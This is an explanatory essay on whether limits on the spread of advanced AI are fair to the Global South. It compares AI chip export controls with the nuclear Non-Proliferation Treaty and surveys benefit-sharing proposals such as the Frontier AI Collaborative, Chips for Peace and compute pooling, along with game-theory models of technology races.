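# International AI benefit-sharing proposals as a response to unequal limits on advanced AI

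## Why do limits on the spread of AI raise a question of fairness?

AI nonproliferation means policies that try to stop dangerous AI capabilities, or the chips and models behind them, from spreading to more states or groups. As in nuclear arms control, where the term comes from, a rule against spreading a capability lets those who already have it keep it. If the rule works, they stay ahead of everyone else for as long as it lasts.

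The countries ahead in AI are the frontier AI states, which host the companies developing the most capable general-purpose systems. These are chiefly the United States and China. Nearly every other country is behind, including some very rich ones, but the gap matters most for the Global South, broadly the low- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Researchers have proposed several ways to give these countries something in return. Some plans offer access to models or computing power, and others offer money. A 2023 proposal, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would set up an international body to develop advanced AI and spread access to it.

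### What AI nonproliferation restricts

The reason to restrict AI is that it is dual-use, meaning people can use it for harm as well as for good. A model that helps a virologist design a vaccine could help somebody else design a virus. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments control dual-use AI roughly as they control the ingredients of nuclear weapons.

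Hendrycks and colleagues would have governments treat specialised AI chips like enriched uranium, because these chips supply most of the large amount of computing power, or compute, needed to train and run a large model. They would also have developers guard a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, because anyone who steals a copy and has enough compute can run it. Many companies already control use by offering only hosted access, which keeps the model on the provider's computers and lets the provider monitor what customers do, limit it or cut it off. Hendrycks and colleagues would keep the riskiest capabilities for vetted users, much as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, only to selected organisations. None of this works on an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and the developer can't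 take them back.

Hendrycks and colleagues most want to stop terrorists and other rogue actors, but actual chip controls reach much further. Since October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, has kept widening its limits on China's access to advanced chips, and its latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, exporters now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. They also need one to ship such chips anywhere if they know the receiving data centre will supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to close a way around the existing controls, since a developer that cannot buy the chips can rent time on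 them in a third country.

The policy causes resentment partly because the five countries are not its target. *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (Al Jazeera, 2026) reports that they are officially labelled an "unacceptable risk of diversion". Singapore's government replied that the country is a "trusted international business hub" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The Brazilian Report complained in *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) that Washington had grouped Brazil with four Southeast Asian hubs without explaining why. The newsletter's best guess at the reason was a project under construction in the port of Pecém.

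Qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States are also exempt. An American cloud company building in São Paulo may therefore avoid a licence that a Brazilian company building there would need. Competition is a motive as well as security. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), from the House of Representatives' Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule partly because it "will help protect America's lead in the AI race".

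The same rule removed an export classification for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. The Trump administration had already announced that it would not enforce the classification. So for now, American export controls apply mainly to chips, and keeping model weights in the country is largely up to the companies.

### The nuclear bargain

Governments faced a version of this problem with nuclear technology. On 8 December 1953 the US president, Dwight Eisenhower, told the United Nations that the knowledge behind atomic weapons would eventually reach other countries, "possibly all others". In *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the nuclear powers contribute some of their uranium and fissionable material to an international agency, which would keep it safe and allocate it to medicine, agriculture and, above all, electricity for "the power-starved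 areas of the world".

Eisenhower named no obligation for the countries on the receiving end. One attraction of the plan, as he saw it, was that it could begin without the quarrels that any worldwide system of inspection would cause. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but the general promise to do without nuclear weapons came only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Its main terms, from the text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (UNODA is the UN's disarmament office), look like this:

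| Article | States with nuclear weapons | States without them |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Will not hand over nuclear weapons or help others to make them | Will not receive, make or seek help in making nuclear weapons |
| III | Will not export nuclear material to the others without safeguards | Accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities |
| IV | Will help to spread peaceful nuclear technology, as will every party able to do so | Keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and may take part in the exchange of equipment and know-how |
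| VI | Will negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament | Make the same promise, with no nuclear weapons to give up |

Many states without nuclear weapons call the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory, and they can point to its definition of a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. vLex's *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* lists the five that qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. China first tested a device a little over two years before the cutoff. India first tested one in 1974, so it could join only as a country without nuclear weapons, and it has never signed.

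The promises also differ in timing and verification. Article II applies from the day a state joins, and inspectors check compliance. Article VI requires states to negotiate in good faith, but it has no deadline and no inspectors. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states can block any amendment. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, so the states without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it lapse if disarmament stalled. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation, reports a widely held view in the Global South that the sharing of peaceful technology fell short of what Article IV promised. There is also evidence that some of the help that did arrive brought countries closer to a weapon.

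The treaty's defenders answer that reactors matter less to a state without nuclear weapons than having neighbours that make the same promise and accept the same inspections. Giving up the bomb alone is risky, but giving it up along with the rest of the region mostly means avoiding an arms race. Defenders can also point to the treaty's membership, which *Non-Proliferation Treaty and Article VI* puts at 191 states, nearly every country in the world. Although Article VI is weak, it is the only binding promise to disarm that the nuclear powers have made in a multilateral treaty.

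That is a good argument for joining, but it does not make the terms equal. A government can consistently think that the treaty keeps its people safer and that five countries got a better deal.

### Fuel without the enrichment plant

Much of the trouble with Article IV concerns enrichment. Most power reactors run on enriched uranium, which has a higher share of one isotope than natural uranium. A plant that can enrich uranium for a reactor can also enrich it further for a bomb. A country with reactors but no enrichment plant depends on foreign sellers, who might cut it off, but if it builds its own plant, it alarms its neighbours.

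The IAEA's fuel bank is meant to ease the first worry without adding to the second. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to power a large city for three years, at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The IAEA owns and controls the stock, which has been available since October 2019.

The bank's uranium is hard to get by design, because the bank must not distort the commercial market. A country qualifies only if exceptional circumstances have interrupted the supply to a power plant and it has failed to get fuel from the market, from another government or by any other means. It also needs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a finding in the latest inspection report that it has diverted no nuclear material, and no open safeguards question before the IAEA's board. It then pays the full cost of restocking the bank. Under the IAEA's supply terms, the country may use the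 uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor, and may not enrich it further, reprocess it or re-export it unless the agency agrees.

This is conditional access, meaning access only for those who accept stated obligations, and several AI proposals work the same way. But the IAEA makes clear that buyers from the bank keep their right to build their own fuel plants.

The bank's effect is hard to judge. In The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, the plant's operators reported that nobody had asked for the reserve since it opened. An unused reserve can still be valuable as insurance, but it is weak evidence that countries will give up self-sufficiency for a promise of supply.

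Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contained an older version of benefit-sharing. It covered peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers of the time hoped to use for jobs like digging canals. The nuclear powers were to make the benefits available cheaply, with no charge for research and development, while keeping control of the devices, but nobody ever set up the service.

### The charge against AI controls, and the reply

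The complaint about AI is simpler because countries asked to accept limits have so far been offered little in return. Hendrycks and colleagues model their controls on nuclear ones but offer no counterpart to Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which protects access to peaceful nuclear technology. Stauffacher doubts that most nations will accept binding rules on extreme risks if the countries that already have the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them".

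Restricted countries stand to lose the income and services that the strongest AI would bring. They also lose some technological self-determination, which is a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology as it chooses, without undue outside control. Most of them have also had little say in international AI governance. Stauffacher cites a UN count in which 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belong to none of the major international AI governance initiatives.

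The main reply is that misuse and accidents would also harm countries without frontier AI. A pandemic from an engineered virus, for example, would spread beyond the country that trained the model. Stauffacher argues that a promise to avoid outcomes that would wreck everyone's development does not really hold back any one country's development. Eisenhower made a similar point in 1953, when he told the UN General Assembly that any danger in the world "is a danger shared by all" and that hope should be shared too.

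Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, argue that highly capable AI would harm poorer countries more than rich ones. Many poorer countries have weak state institutions and frequent armed conflict. Outside powers and smugglers could bring AI weapons into those conflicts, as they already do with drones, and a capable enough model might guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon.

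The shared-risk reply seems right as far as it goes. A country with few hospital beds has more reason than most to want virus-design tools kept scarce. But the paper covers six dangers, and some have little to do with the spread of AI. Abungu and colleagues expect companies in rich countries to automate the telemarketing and IT work they now send abroad, and they expect most of the gains from AI to go to the countries that build it. Nonproliferation does not address these problems and could easily make them worse. The reply therefore supports limits on a fairly narrow set of capabilities, those that could kill large numbers of people across borders. It is weaker support for limits on general-purpose chips, and it does not justify limits meant to protect someone's lead in AI.

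Frontier AI states also have a practical reason to care what other countries think. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could do a lot to determine whether AI leads to a global catastrophe. They may host the data centres where developers train dangerous models. They have programmers who can fine-tune open-weight models (train them further for new purposes). They also have a long record of shaping multilateral rules, for instance on climate and drug patents. Two of those three countries are now on the BIS list. Monitoring data centres in such countries will be much easier with their governments' help, and a government that feels cheated has less reason to give it.

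### Where the nuclear comparison fails

AI looks easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. On this basis, he proposes an "NPT for AI", under which a country could import advanced chips only if it had a certified system for regulating frontier AI. He concedes that the scheme would be much less useful if better algorithms reduced the compute a frontier model needs.

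AI differs from nuclear technology in other ways, most of which make a fair exchange harder. A country can give up nuclear weapons without losing any electricity. But AI is general-purpose, and Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues judge its likely effects comparable to those of the steam engine and electric power, so a country that goes without the strongest systems may be worse off in every part of its economy. AI also has no equivalent of the enrichment level, which inspectors can measure to tell nuclear fuel from bomb material, and the same model may produce both a vaccine and a virus.

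Eisenhower could offer uranium because his government had it, but private companies develop and own most of the strongest AI models. A government that promised foreigners access to these models would first have to buy that access or compel the companies to provide it.

Finally, people all over the world already use AI, whereas only five countries had nuclear weapons when the NPT set its limits. Stauffacher notes that China releases several of its leading models with open weights, while two Swiss universities have published a model called Apertus along with its training data and methods. Nonproliferation can now restrict only the newest and most capable systems, and which systems those are changes every few months. An offer of last year's model would be worth little to a country that can download something similar for free.

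Benefit sharing, which the proposals would offer in return, means deliberate efforts to widen or speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits. These efforts can provide cheap hosted access, chips, training for local engineers or a share of the profits. A rich country could do any of this without asking for anything back, as Eisenhower first suggested with uranium, though most of the AI bargains attach conditions.

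## How would the Frontier AI Collaborative and similar bargains exchange access for restraint?

The Frontier AI Collaborative would be partly ordinary aid and partly a bargain. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlined it as one of four bodies the world might need. The other three would build scientific agreement about AI, set and perhaps police safety standards, and carry out safety research. The paper's eleven authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, so some worked for companies the Collaborative would have to deal with.

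The Collaborative would be a public-private partnership funded jointly by member states and international development programmes. It would buy access to advanced AI from the companies that make it, pay those companies to develop something more suitable, or build its own systems, and then distribute the results. Ho and colleagues suggest that it could serve people whom the AI industry neglects. "More speculatively", they write, it could also give states a legitimate way to get powerful AI, partly as a reward for accepting limits on it.

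### Buying AI as Gavi buys vaccines

The market might neglect a country for several reasons. A model may work badly in local languages or reflect somebody else's values. The price may be too high for most people there. And companies that fear imitation may not give outsiders enough access to adapt a model, even where the adapted version would do a lot of good.

Ho and colleagues cite Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, a public-private partnership that pays for immunisation in low-income countries, as one example of how to deal with this. Gavi funds new vaccines and negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies. It also uses advance market commitments, in which donors promise to buy a vaccine on agreed terms before it exists, so that the manufacturer can count on paying customers. An AI version might promise to pay for a medical model that works well in Hausa, for example, and then negotiate a single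 price for thirty countries.

The comparison with vaccines works well for buying, since poor countries can probably get better terms together than separately, but less well for what happens afterwards. A vaccine needs a clinic and a fridge, but it will protect a child in a country with no drug industry. Access to an AI model is of little use without electricity, internet connections, trained people and local firms to turn it into something useful. Ho and colleagues say that the obstacles "run much deeper than access alone", and they would have the Collaborative pay for education and infrastructure too. That would make it a large development agency, and one of their two main doubts about the whole idea is whether it would do more good than other development programmes could.

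### Access as a reward

Gavi doesn't ask countries to give anything up the way an arms-control treaty does. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, lists Gavi as an example of unrestricted sharing and the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank as one of conditional sharing. Ho and colleagues draw on both, but the fuel bank is the better guide to their more speculative purpose.

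The Collaborative would offer membership and access to its safe technology to countries that joined a governance regime, which might require them to regulate AI more strictly at home or restrict its military use. Ho and colleagues also hope that a neutral coalition with powerful AI would ease a race between great powers, because falling behind a rival would matter less to a country that could rely on the coalition.

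The Collaborative could also use its systems to repair security holes in critical infrastructure, counter disinformation campaigns, look for misuse of other AI systems and check whether countries were obeying the rules. Its experts would get a head start on studying the threats other systems were likely to pose. Ho and colleagues think this protective work would be especially useful if training costs fell so far that many groups could build a dangerous model.

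Ho and colleagues' other main doubt is that these same systems could be misused. A model good enough to find the holes in a power grid's software before an attacker does would also be very useful to the attacker. The more widely the Collaborative spread control over such a model, the more chances people would have to steal its weights. Ho and colleagues therefore want tight restrictions on where the weights can go. They add that the Collaborative may have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or admit only states that have already joined a governance regime.

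Limiting access to governments that accept the rules makes sense for security but is poorly suited to aid. The people a Gavi for AI should reach may live under a government that rejects the rules, and a vaccine programme has little reason to turn away a child because of her government's weapons policy. Some governments would be willing to sign but too poor to enforce the rules. The separate standards body that Ho and colleagues propose could help them with money and technical support, but it could not help people whose governments refuse to sign.

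The authors write that the Collaborative "may indeed be a viable way of spreading AI benefits", but they question whether it could compete with other ways of helping the same people. They also say it is unclear whether the bargain is viable. That depends on whether the Collaborative could hold AI powerful enough to affect international stability without letting dangerous systems spread.

They also leave most of the institution undesigned, including how much each member would pay, how votes would work and who would decide that a state was too dangerous to admit. Votes and money are hard to separate, because the countries that paid most would probably want the most say, and the countries with the greatest need would pay least.

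Ho and colleagues also leave open whether the Collaborative would buy AI or build it. Belfield estimates that the data centre for a frontier training run in 2030 could require hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. A body funded partly from development budgets is very unlikely to raise that much. If it buys AI instead, it can get only what the companies and their governments are willing to sell.

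### Three later bargains

Later writers focused more on the bargain and who would enforce it. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes its name and some of its logic from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen (2024) asks what the US government could get in return for sharing. Belfield (written in 2024, posted in 2025) combines the "NPT for AI", which he calls a Secure Chips Agreement, with a joint project to build frontier AI.

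| Proposal | Who offers | What they offer | To whom | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | The United States and its democratic allies; the countries that gain most from AI must contribute | Advanced chips, frontier AI and a share of its benefits | Most states willing to join, especially in the Global South | They regulate frontier AI at home and help to keep high-risk AI from non-members |
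| Strategic benefit sharing | The US government | Money, monitored access to models, security help or a say in decisions | Allies and rivals, case by case | They join a safety coalition or help to secure the American lead |
| Secure Chips Agreement | The countries that make advanced chips | Permission to import them in large quantities | Any country that qualifies | It has a certified system for regulating frontier AI |
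| Allied partnership | The United States | Access to a jointly funded frontier model | Allied democracies and companies | They bring money or resources and accept strict security; they may also have to join the Secure Chips Agreement |

Chips for Peace comes closest to the nuclear bargain. O'Keefe intends its three commitments (safety regulation, benefit sharing and nonproliferation) to support one another. Shared benefits would compensate members for the cost of regulation, while export controls would stop outsiders from undercutting them. Compliance would rest on expert inspections, peer reviews among members, and the intelligence and diplomatic efforts of the strongest states. A country that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of access to frontier hardware and software.

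O'Keefe wants the likely recipients "in the driver's seat" when members decide what the benefits should be, because China may offer technology with fewer conditions. He also warns that if a recipient quits and keeps the chips and model weights, the agreement will have spread what it was supposed to contain. The benefits must therefore be worth having but useless to a defector, and O'Keefe doesn't claim to know how to achieve both. He also leaves open the questions of funding and whether non-democracies could join.

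Belfield's chip agreement handles defection better, because chips go out of date. A country that broke the rules could keep the chips it had, but without new ones it would soon fall behind the frontier. It could buy chips again if it went back to following the rules. The agreement would also be narrow, since by Belfield's figures state-of-the-art AI chips are less than 1% of all high-end chips.

He admits that critics may call the agreement unfair for the same reasons as the NPT, and that big buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent it. He answers that chip controls exist anyway and that his version would at least offer a way out of them. That is a decent answer for China, which faced the strictest controls in 2024, but a worse one for countries that could otherwise buy chips freely.

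The US "AI diffusion rule", as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it, divided the world into a small group of close allies, a group under arms embargoes and a large middle category. The Trump administration was already planning to replace it before it took effect. Under Belfield's test, a country in the middle category could at least improve its position by passing and enforcing a law, which gives the agreement a clear advantage over sorting countries by their friendship with Washington.

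The allied partnership would share much more, but with far fewer countries. The United States, other liberal democracies and the leading companies would pay for huge computing clusters and train frontier models on them. Participants could use a model through a central service, or licensed organisations in each country could receive the weights under monitoring. Belfield compares the arrangement to the F-35 fighter programme, which places allies in tiers according to how much they paid. He expects the US government to make the decisions and the other participants to be content with consultation and the right to leave.

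Belfield's plan would share the most powerful AI mostly among rich countries, and it discusses the Global South mainly in a footnote. Belfield suggests there that poorer countries might have something to trade, such as training data or help in preventing misuse, but leaves the question to further research.

Justen is franker about what countries might demand in return for restraint. He distinguishes benefit sharing from power-sharing, which changes the balance of power between giver and receiver. Money or monitored access might persuade a country to pass a safety law, but a country asked to give up its own advanced AI programme might demand model weights or a veto over how the United States uses its strongest systems. Justen thinks a deal with China could require power-sharing, since otherwise China might give up its programme and be left with little if the United States broke its promise.

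He also warns that if the United States pays countries to slow down, a country that wants payment has a reason to speed up first.

A softer approach would not require a treaty. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised the US government to support useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing power. The hope is that governments with good American tools will see little need to build rival ones.

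### When a race can be bought off

Two related papers from 2022 bear on whether a country would take such a deal. They use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, to study this kind of race.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to be the first to use a powerful technology. In each round, a state can wait and learn more, or deploy what it has. The most capable version gives it the best chance of winning but also the highest chance of a disaster. Each state loses 1 point if there is a disaster, none if it wins, and between 0 and 1 if its rival wins, depending on how hostile the two are. Both would therefore rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

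In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, a state that is behind holds back unless it catches up, provided that hostility is moderate or the state has little chance of winning. If hostility is high and the state is fairly capable, it cuts corners to win, and the danger falls when it draws level. Helping a weaker rival could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on where the rival starts. But the model doesn't let states offer technology to rivals in return for staying out of the race, as O'Keefe and the others propose.

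Stafford and Trager (2022) add this trade in *The IAEA Solution*. Their model has two states, a leader and a laggard. In each round, either can pay for research, which sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both. Discoveries are useful in themselves, and more useful to a state that doesn't have to share them. Any new discovery might also be "transformative AI", which ends the race. The winner then receives a benefit in every later round, and the loser incurs a loss.

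Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the last, transformative discovery for itself. If either side cheats, they race until the end.

Stafford and Trager show why paying the laggard in cash rather than technology can fail. A laggard that receives a lump sum can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once it is so far ahead that the laggard can't catch up. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal at the start. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing, and that threat gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

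Whether both sides accept the deal depends on how far the laggard trails the leader. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, a laggard that is one discovery behind would rather race. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather race than share. Both prefer the deal only when the gap is two discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and it appears when winning matters a lot and the everyday benefits of AI are moderately large. If the everyday benefits are small, a distant laggard gives up without receiving anything. If they are very large, both sides race whatever the gap. The everyday benefits of AI already look large, which makes a deal less likely if the model is roughly correct.

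Stafford and Trager's model gives reasons for more optimism. Some deals survive even when neither side can fully check what the other is doing, and a leader may share with a very distant laggard if it fears accidents from the laggard's own research. But the model has only two players, and a real leader would have to worry about what a third country might do with the same technology.

### A worked example

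A much simpler sum shows how sharing can defeat its own purpose. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose that a country must choose between a race and a deal. Let *s* be the value of the promised benefit and *q* the chance that the other side delivers it. Let *V* be the prize for winning the race, *p* the country's chance of winning and *c* the cost of taking part. The country stays out if

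*qs* ≥ *pV* − *c*

Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a country, racing costs 15, and the country has a 20% chance of winning. Racing is then worth 0.2 × 100 − 15 = 5. If the deal promises a benefit worth 10, with an 80% chance of delivery, it is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the country stays out of the race.

Now suppose that the shared technology raises its chance of winning to 30%. Racing is then worth 15 and the deal is still worth 8, so it races. To keep it out, the other side would have to promise a benefit of nearly 19 instead of 10. The original deal fails once the chance of winning passes 23%, so sharing can accidentally add no more than three percentage points. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) studies races in which a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. In such a race, even a little shared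 technology could add those three points.

Whether the country accepts the deal depends as much on its trust that the benefits will be delivered as on technology. If its chance of winning stays at 20% but it thinks delivery is less than 50% likely, the deal is worth less than 5 to it, so it races anyway.

It is hard to improve one of these numbers without worsening the other. Hosted access adds fairly little to a country's chance of building a rival, but it is a weak promise because the provider can end it. The provider can't take back model weights, but they may help the recipient race. Stafford and Trager accept some of that danger because the laggard's ability to race gives the leader a reason to keep its promises. O'Keefe wants benefits that a defector can't use, which would be safer but would remove much of the recipient's threat.

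Justen suggests ways to make a promise firmer without handing over more technology. Both sides could move in small, reversible steps. Each could also leave something valuable with a third party, who would give it to the other side if the depositor cheated. But he concedes that these measures may stop working late in a race. A country whose AI protected it from retaliation could break almost any promise with little consequence, and other countries might refuse to deal with it long before it had that protection.

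Most countries, though, have too little chance of winning for racing to be worthwhile. A country with a 1% chance would lose 14 by racing, so it would stay out even without an offer. A leader that cares only about the race has no reason to offer it benefits, unless the country has some other leverage, such as data centres or a place in the chip supply chain. Such a leader would make its best offers to countries that could plausibly build frontier AI themselves, and very few of those are in the Global South.

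## What could be shared without spreading dangerous capabilities?

Governments and companies also share technology for reasons other than buying off a rival. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), groups these reasons into three motives. The first is inclusive growth, which means raising incomes in poorer countries sooner than the market would. The second is technological self-determination. The third is geopolitical, since a frontier AI state may want help with its export controls, customers for its companies, or other countries' agreement to safety rules.

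These motives call for different kinds of help. A finance minister who wants growth may be content with cheap access to an American model, while one who worries about depending on American companies will want chips and engineers. Dennis and colleagues divide what rich countries could share into development resources, access to finished systems, and money. Development resources generally give a country the most control over the technology, but they are also the hardest to keep from people who would misuse them. Money is much safer to share but gives the recipient no say in how developers build models.

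### Compute, data and skills

To develop AI, a country needs compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train a model. Compute is especially flexible because developers can use it to train a small model, adapt an existing one or run an application. Dennis and colleagues suggest that donors subsidise cloud computing for developers in poorer countries, or that states pay into a common pool, as European countries do to share the machines at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory.

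India is building a national pool of GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*, a summary of a February 2026 conference session, reports that the country aims to deploy more than 38,000 of them as public infrastructure. Saurabh Garg, an Indian official, also described a proposed platform called Maitri, which would offer compute, data and models as digital public goods.

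A pool like this benefits developers first, and everyone else only once those developers make something useful. They might well do so, since most leading models work best in English and their makers have little reason to study a crop disease found in two countries. But chips don't help much without people who can use them. According to one count that Dennis and colleagues cite, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. If a country has no good AI jobs, most of the people it trains may leave to work abroad.

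The danger of sharing a pool of chips depends largely on how its managers divide it. If they split 38,000 chips equally among 1,000 teams, each would get 38, enough to adapt a model to Amharic but far too few to train a frontier model. A single team with the whole pool for six months might produce a model that would worry other governments. Limiting each team's share still wouldn't stop all misuse, because modifying an open-weight model takes far less compute than training a new one.

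Dennis and colleagues therefore see advantages in cloud computing, which a provider can withdraw. The provider can also classify customers' workloads to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. Controls built into chips might eventually do a similar job, but they need much more research. Dennis and colleagues also worry that if sharing creates more frontier developers, all of them may feel pressure to skimp on safety testing, as in the race models.

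Some people want to create more frontier developers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and several partner organisations, proposes that a group of "AI bridge powers" pool their resources and build frontier models jointly. It describes the project as essential to those countries' sovereignty and security. The project would give its members far more control than a cloud subsidy would, but it would also create at least one more organisation whose model weights could be a target for theft.

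Countries that start with access to cloud computing may later want infrastructure of their own. T20 South Africa's *Unlocking AI Capacity in Low-and Middle-Income Countries (LMICs)* (2025), from the think-tank forum attached to South Africa's G20 presidency, describes this as a common pattern among countries that begin with donor-supported cloud services. Owning the infrastructure makes sense for self-determination, but it also removes the provider's power to cut off a dangerous user.

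An international pool would need an organiser. T20 Brasil, the T20 forum under Brazil's G20 presidency, wanted the G20 to agree on how to govern compute fairly. The United States then took over the G20 presidency for 2026. In *The relevance of the G20 for a southern digital governance agenda*, Gurumurthy and Chami saw early signs that development would give way to private-sector interests.

### What civilian nuclear aid did

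Governments have shared dual-use resources before, with mixed results. After Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, they supplied reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States.

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether India was typical, using data on more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received more of this help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire a bomb, especially if they also faced military threats. Fuhrmann argues that peaceful aid provides materials and trained scientists, which makes a bomb look cheaper and leaders more confident that they could build one.

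Critics have challenged the result on several grounds. A government that already wants the option of a bomb has good reason to ask for a reactor, so the ambition may cause the aid rather than the reverse. Counting agreements also gives a modest scientific exchange the same weight as a large reactor deal. Matthew Kroenig, who studies the same question, mostly blames "sensitive" assistance, such as help with enrichment plants or with reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. Few countries have ever started a weapons programme, so a handful of cases can change the statistics substantially.

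In a 2017 article, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Nicholas Miller accepted that a nuclear energy programme makes a country more able to build a bomb. But he argued that it also makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and exposes the country to sanctions that could cut off fuel and equipment for its power stations. In his analysis, these political effects largely offset the added technical ability.

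The dispute still leaves support for the fairly modest claim that civilian help can bring a country closer to a weapon, and that the danger is greatest when the help is directly relevant to making weapons and the recipient has enemies. For AI, this suggests much more caution about sharing the weights of a model that can design pathogens than about sharing university courses in machine learning. Miller's argument also somewhat supports conditional access, since a country that relies on foreign compute could lose it by breaking the rules.

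Beyond that, the nuclear evidence is little help in assessing the risk that someone will misuse shared AI. Fuhrmann studied decisions by governments, which needed years and large industrial plants to make a bomb. Someone who misuses an AI model may need only a laptop and an account, and may be acting against the wishes of the government that received the help.

### Access to finished models

Hosted access avoids part of this problem because the provider keeps control of the model. Its safeguards are imperfect, and each new user might bypass them, so wider access adds risk, but the provider can tighten them after something goes wrong.

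Governments can pay for this kind of access as they pay for other exports. The Export-Import Bank of the United States, which helps foreign customers buy American goods, authorised nearly $8 million for purchases of AI technology between January 2020 and September 2023. The programme was very small, but it gave buyers useful tools and brought American companies customers who might otherwise have bought from China.

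Price is the obvious obstacle. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month, or $240 a year, in rich and poor countries alike. The World Bank counted a country as low-income if its average income was $1,145 a year or less. The subscription would have taken about 21% of a person's income at that upper limit, and a larger share at lower incomes, which is why Dennis and colleagues write "at least 20%". At an income of $600, it would have taken 40%.

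A limited version of ChatGPT was available without a paid subscription, but a software company in a poor country would care more about the cost of building on a model. Dennis and colleagues calculate that moderate use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's best models, cost about $18 a month, or roughly 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. However, the price of a given level of capability was falling quickly.

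Charging less in poorer countries is normal for software and streaming services, but Dennis and colleagues found that no leading AI developer was doing so. They doubted it would happen on a large scale because some developers were losing money and customers in rich countries could use a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to claim the discount.

Regional pricing has since appeared in a limited form. In August 2025 OpenAI launched a cheaper plan, ChatGPT Go, in India at 399 rupees a month, just under $5, and later extended it to other countries. Go has lower limits and fewer features than the $20 subscription, but a year of it costs about $55, or 5% of an income of $1,145.

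Even a free model is useless to someone who can't get online. *Three critical leverage points for AI* (2025) reports that over 90% of the world's people have electricity, but about 2.6 billion, mostly in rural areas, are offline. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, more recently estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 37% of people were online in 2023, and women were 37% less likely than men to use mobile internet. Places connected to electricity may also lose power for hours a day, which is a much bigger problem for running a data centre than for charging a phone.

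Computing power is even more unevenly distributed. *Financing the AI Triad*, an Oxford white paper (Velasco, Adan et al., 2026), cites a 2024 estimate that Africa had less than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity and 17% of its people. New construction may widen the gap, because about 75% of the capacity being built in September 2025 was in the United States, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide*.

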